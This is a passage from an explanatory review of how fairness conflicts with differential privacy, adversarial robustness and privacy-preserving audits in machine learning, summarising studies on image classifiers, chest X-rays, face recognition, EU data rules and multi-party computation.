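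Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, separated the effects of clipping and noise using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They kept 500 training images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary model recognised 97% of the 8s. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered this to 93%, but both together, at an ε of about 6, lowered it to 77%. Accuracy on the digit 2 fell only from 99% to 98%.

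They also trained a model to classify faces as male or female, using 29,500 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training lowered accuracy more for darker-skinned people. This evidence is weaker than the digit results, because most or all of the darker-skinned faces came from a different image collection and the test set contained only about 83 of them.

### Attempts to close the gap

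*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) was an early attempt to remove the unequal loss of accuracy by giving each group its own clipping limit. This method requires the developer to know which group each person in the training set belongs to.

Other methods lower the clipping limit automatically as gradients shrink. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example to show how this can favour the larger group. Suppose 60% of data points have the value 0 and 40% have the value 1. A program estimates their average, 0.4, by letting each point pull the estimate towards itself. Once the clipping limit is tiny, every point pulls equally hard however far away it is, so the larger group outweighs the smaller one and the estimate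 moves to the majority's value, 0.

Their remedy sets a minimum for the limit. On pictures of clothing and on a version of MNIST with few 8s, this raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points compared with no minimum, and 5 points compared with a constant limit.

Developers can also tune the training settings for the private model instead of reusing those of an ordinary one. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, found that this does not reliably remove the performance gap between groups. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they compared people with and without glasses. Tuning narrowed the gap in AUC but not in accuracy, and both gaps stayed wider than without private training. Because the groups differed by glasses, the result is little evidence about gaps by race or sex. Tuning on private data also leaks some information,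 which a full privacy calculation has to include.

The most encouraging results come from medicine. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it privately on chest X-rays. On one large dataset, its AUC was 79.5% at ε = 8, compared with 81.1% without privacy. The gaps between groups defined by age, sex and race were not systematically larger than in the non-private model, though they varied more for small groups. They report the same for some models trained from scratch, and suggest that the gaps in earlier work came from poor private models rather than from privacy itself.

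Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, reached a similar conclusion with 193,311 chest X-rays from a German hospital. Private training largely did not widen gaps by age or sex, but there were signs that it reduced accuracy more for difficult diagnoses and subgroups. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review, found that few medical studies examine fairness, and most of those test only one privacy level.

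Results for image generators are more mixed. In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) trained generators on faces with differential privacy, used the generated faces to train classifiers, and tested those classifiers on real photographs. On FairFace, which is labelled by race, sex and age, rarer groups lost more performance at ε = 10, with a correlation of −0.73 between a group's share of the data and its loss. At ε = 1 the correlation vanished, probably because the classifiers were barely better than guessing for any group, with an average AUC of 0.51. On CelebA, the share of pictures with an attribute did not predict the loss at either value of ε. Archbold and colleagues suggest that noise does more damage to attributes visible in only a small part of the face, such as glasses.

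Unequal losses are therefore common but avoidable in at least some realistic settings. A hospital with a good pretrained model and hundreds of thousands of images has reason to expect a small disparity, but a developer with only a few dozen images of some group can't assume this and has to measure it.

### Adversarial training and difficult classes

Adversarial training can widen gaps between classes even when every class has the same number of images. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed this on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

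| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary model misclassified every attacked image in all four classes. Adversarial training made every class more robust, but the cat class gained the least robustness and lost the most accuracy on clean images.

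Xu and colleagues proved that this can happen when one class is more varied than the other. For example, a single feature might follow a bell curve centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1 in a compact class, and one centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 2 in a varied class. The boundary with the lowest total error, at −0.34, misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the varied class.

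If an attacker can move any value by 1 towards the other class, the most robust boundary is at 0.24, which best separates bell curves centred on −1 and 1. Near the middle, the compact class now has more examples than the varied one, so giving it more room lowers the total error. The compact class then has an error of 1.3% on clean data and 10.8% under attack, compared with 18.9% and 35.2% for the varied class. More data would not help, because each boundary is already the best for its purpose.

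Training can aim for more even error rates across classes. Xu and colleagues measured each class's error on held-out images and gave more weight to classes with errors well above average. In another version, they also trained those classes against larger changes to the images.

| Training | Average clean error | Worst class, clean | Average error under attack | Worst class, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
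| Standard adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| With reweighting | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| With reweighting and larger changes | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Reweighting cut the worst clean error by a third with almost no increase in the average. (The paper gives slightly different clean errors for cats in different places.) Reweighting improved robustness less, because putting more weight on a class's attacked images made attacks succeed less often but raised that class's clean error. All these tests used a simple gradient attack, and AutoAttack would probably find more errors. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023), which reviews several later methods, still calls the fairness of adversarially trained models unsatisfactory.

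### From object classes to groups of people

A group of people usually includes members of more than one of the classes a model has to choose between. A smile detector, for example, has to separate smiling faces from others, but it doesn't have to tell women from men. Adversarial training would widen the performance gap between women and men only if one group's pictures were more varied or closer to the boundary between smiling and not smiling.

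Face recognition is a closer parallel. NIST found that pairs of different people get higher match scores in some groups than in others. An impostor from a higher-scoring group starts closer to the match threshold and should need a smaller change to pass, but this is inferred from the scores, not demonstrated by an attack.

In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) compared how easily attacks succeed for different groups in two face datasets, and found that models were less robust for some groups than for others. This does not by itself show that adversarial training widens the gap. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) combined adversarial training with three ways of enforcing fairness and reported error rates separately for white and Black people. These error rates came from census records, which have far fewer features than a photograph, though the paper also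 includes tests on CelebA, a face dataset. The evidence for faces is thin, so a developer who uses adversarial training on a face model should measure errors under attack for each group.

### The privacy cost of equal error rates

Making error rates more equal can weaken the privacy of the people it is meant to help. Suppose a training set has 950 pictures of one group and 50 of another. If a developer gives each of the 50 pictures 19 times the weight in the loss, so that both groups count equally, the model can memorise those pictures more easily.

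In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2021) found that fairness constraints made membership inference more successful, mainly against the disadvantaged group. The increase was larger when the training data were more biased. This fits Duddu, Szyller and Asokan's conjecture that memorisation underlies such side effects, since models are more likely to memorise rare records.

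By contrast, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, found that the usual attacks, which rely on confidence scores, worked poorly against fair binary classifiers. They then built a stronger attack that compares the fair model's outputs with those of the original. A fair model may therefore be safe if attackers can query only that model, but not if the company has also released the original.

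Differential privacy would limit the leak, but it interferes with the reweighting. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that the usual guarantee does not hold if some records get extra weight after clipping. Applying the weight before clipping preserves the guarantee, but clipping may then remove most of the extra influence.

### Audits that need sensitive data

Fairness audits can also conflict with privacy law. To compare a passport gate's error rates between ethnic groups, an auditor needs to know the travellers' ethnicity, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing such data by default. Consent is one exception, but He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* that it may not be valid when, for example, a job seeker does not feel free to refuse an employer.

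The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, as part of the Digital Omnibus. The Omnibus took effect in amended form in July 2026, so a company relying on the exception should check the wording now in force, especially how strict the necessity test is.

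Multi-party computation is a cryptographic technique that lets two organisations compute a result together without showing each other their data. Suppose the number 1 stands for a traveller's ethnic group. A program picks a random number, say 37, and makes two shares, 1 + 37 = 38 and 1 − 37 = −36. The airport stores one share and an independent body stores the other. The average of the two shares is 1, but neither share alone reveals the group if the random number comes from a wide enough range. The two organisations can then compute each group's error rate from the shares without either seeing an individual's group.

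In He and colleagues' version, the independent body creates the shares, so travellers have to trust it not to keep the original answer. Creating the shares on the traveller's phone would avoid this. The method also protects only the inputs, so if a group has one member, its error rate reveals what happened to that person.

Auditors can hide such cases by adding differentially private noise to the results, but this makes the results less precise. He and colleagues cite work in which noisy fairness measures were reliable at ε = 0.5 with 1,000 records, but at ε = 0.05 only with more than 5,000. Precision also depends on the size of each group. A standard way to protect a count at ε = 0.5 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8. Noise of this size would shift the error rate of a group of 2,000 by about 0.14 percentage points, and that of a group of 20 by about 14.

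Volunteers can supply the data instead, as they did for the face and body images in FHIBE. A survey by He and colleagues asked 833 job seekers in Europe about audits based on multi-party computation. Respondents ranked privacy protection among the most important features when asked directly, but gave more weight to the audit's fairness goal and the payment when choosing between complete scenarios. They were also more willing to take part when the audit required more data, perhaps because their contribution seemed more useful. The choices were hypothetical, so actual participation may differ.

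Volunteers may also be unrepresentative. If a gate wrongly stops 2% of a group, and those people are five times as likely to join the audit as the rest of the group, the auditor would measure an error rate of about 9%. Recruiting people for a new test avoids this bias, but the test may not reproduce the lighting and crowds at the gate.

### Which conflicts better methods could remove

Scarce data on the smaller group explain much of the unequal accuracy loss from privacy noise, the leakage from heavily weighted records, and the imprecision of noisy audits. Collecting more pictures of that group would reduce all three problems, but it would also mean asking a larger share of its members to give up their data, a burden the larger group does not face.

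Other conflicts come from the method and can be avoided. These include conflicts caused by clipping limits that shrink too far, badly chosen settings, and shares created by an outside body. Part of the gap from adversarial training is also avoidable, because the usual objective optimizes average robustness without accounting for how errors are distributed.

Some conflicts would remain even with perfect methods. In the bell-curve example, moving the boundary to −0.33 makes the error under attack equal for both classes, at 25.2%. The average error was 23.0% before the move, so equalizing the classes raises the average by about two percentage points, however good the training is.

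Strong privacy also limits what any model can learn about a very small group. If a group has three pictures in the training set, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, replacing all three changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.3, or about 1.35, so no method with this guarantee could learn much about the group. With 50 pictures and ε = 8, the limit is far too loose to matter. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that such limits cannot explain the gaps seen in practice.

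Exact fairness is incompatible with differential privacy when δ is zero. If private training could produce a model from one training set, it could also produce that model from any other set of the same size. A model that gives different answers to different people will have unequal error rates on some of those sets, so only a model that gives everyone the same answer is certain to be exactly fair on its training set. Cummings, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved a related impossibility in *On the Compatibility of Privacy and Fairness*, but also showed that approximate fairness and privacy can coexist.

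Finally, an audit depends on people disclosing their group in some form. Cryptography can hide a traveller's group from the airport, but it cannot fill in the missing data when a traveller declines to disclose it.
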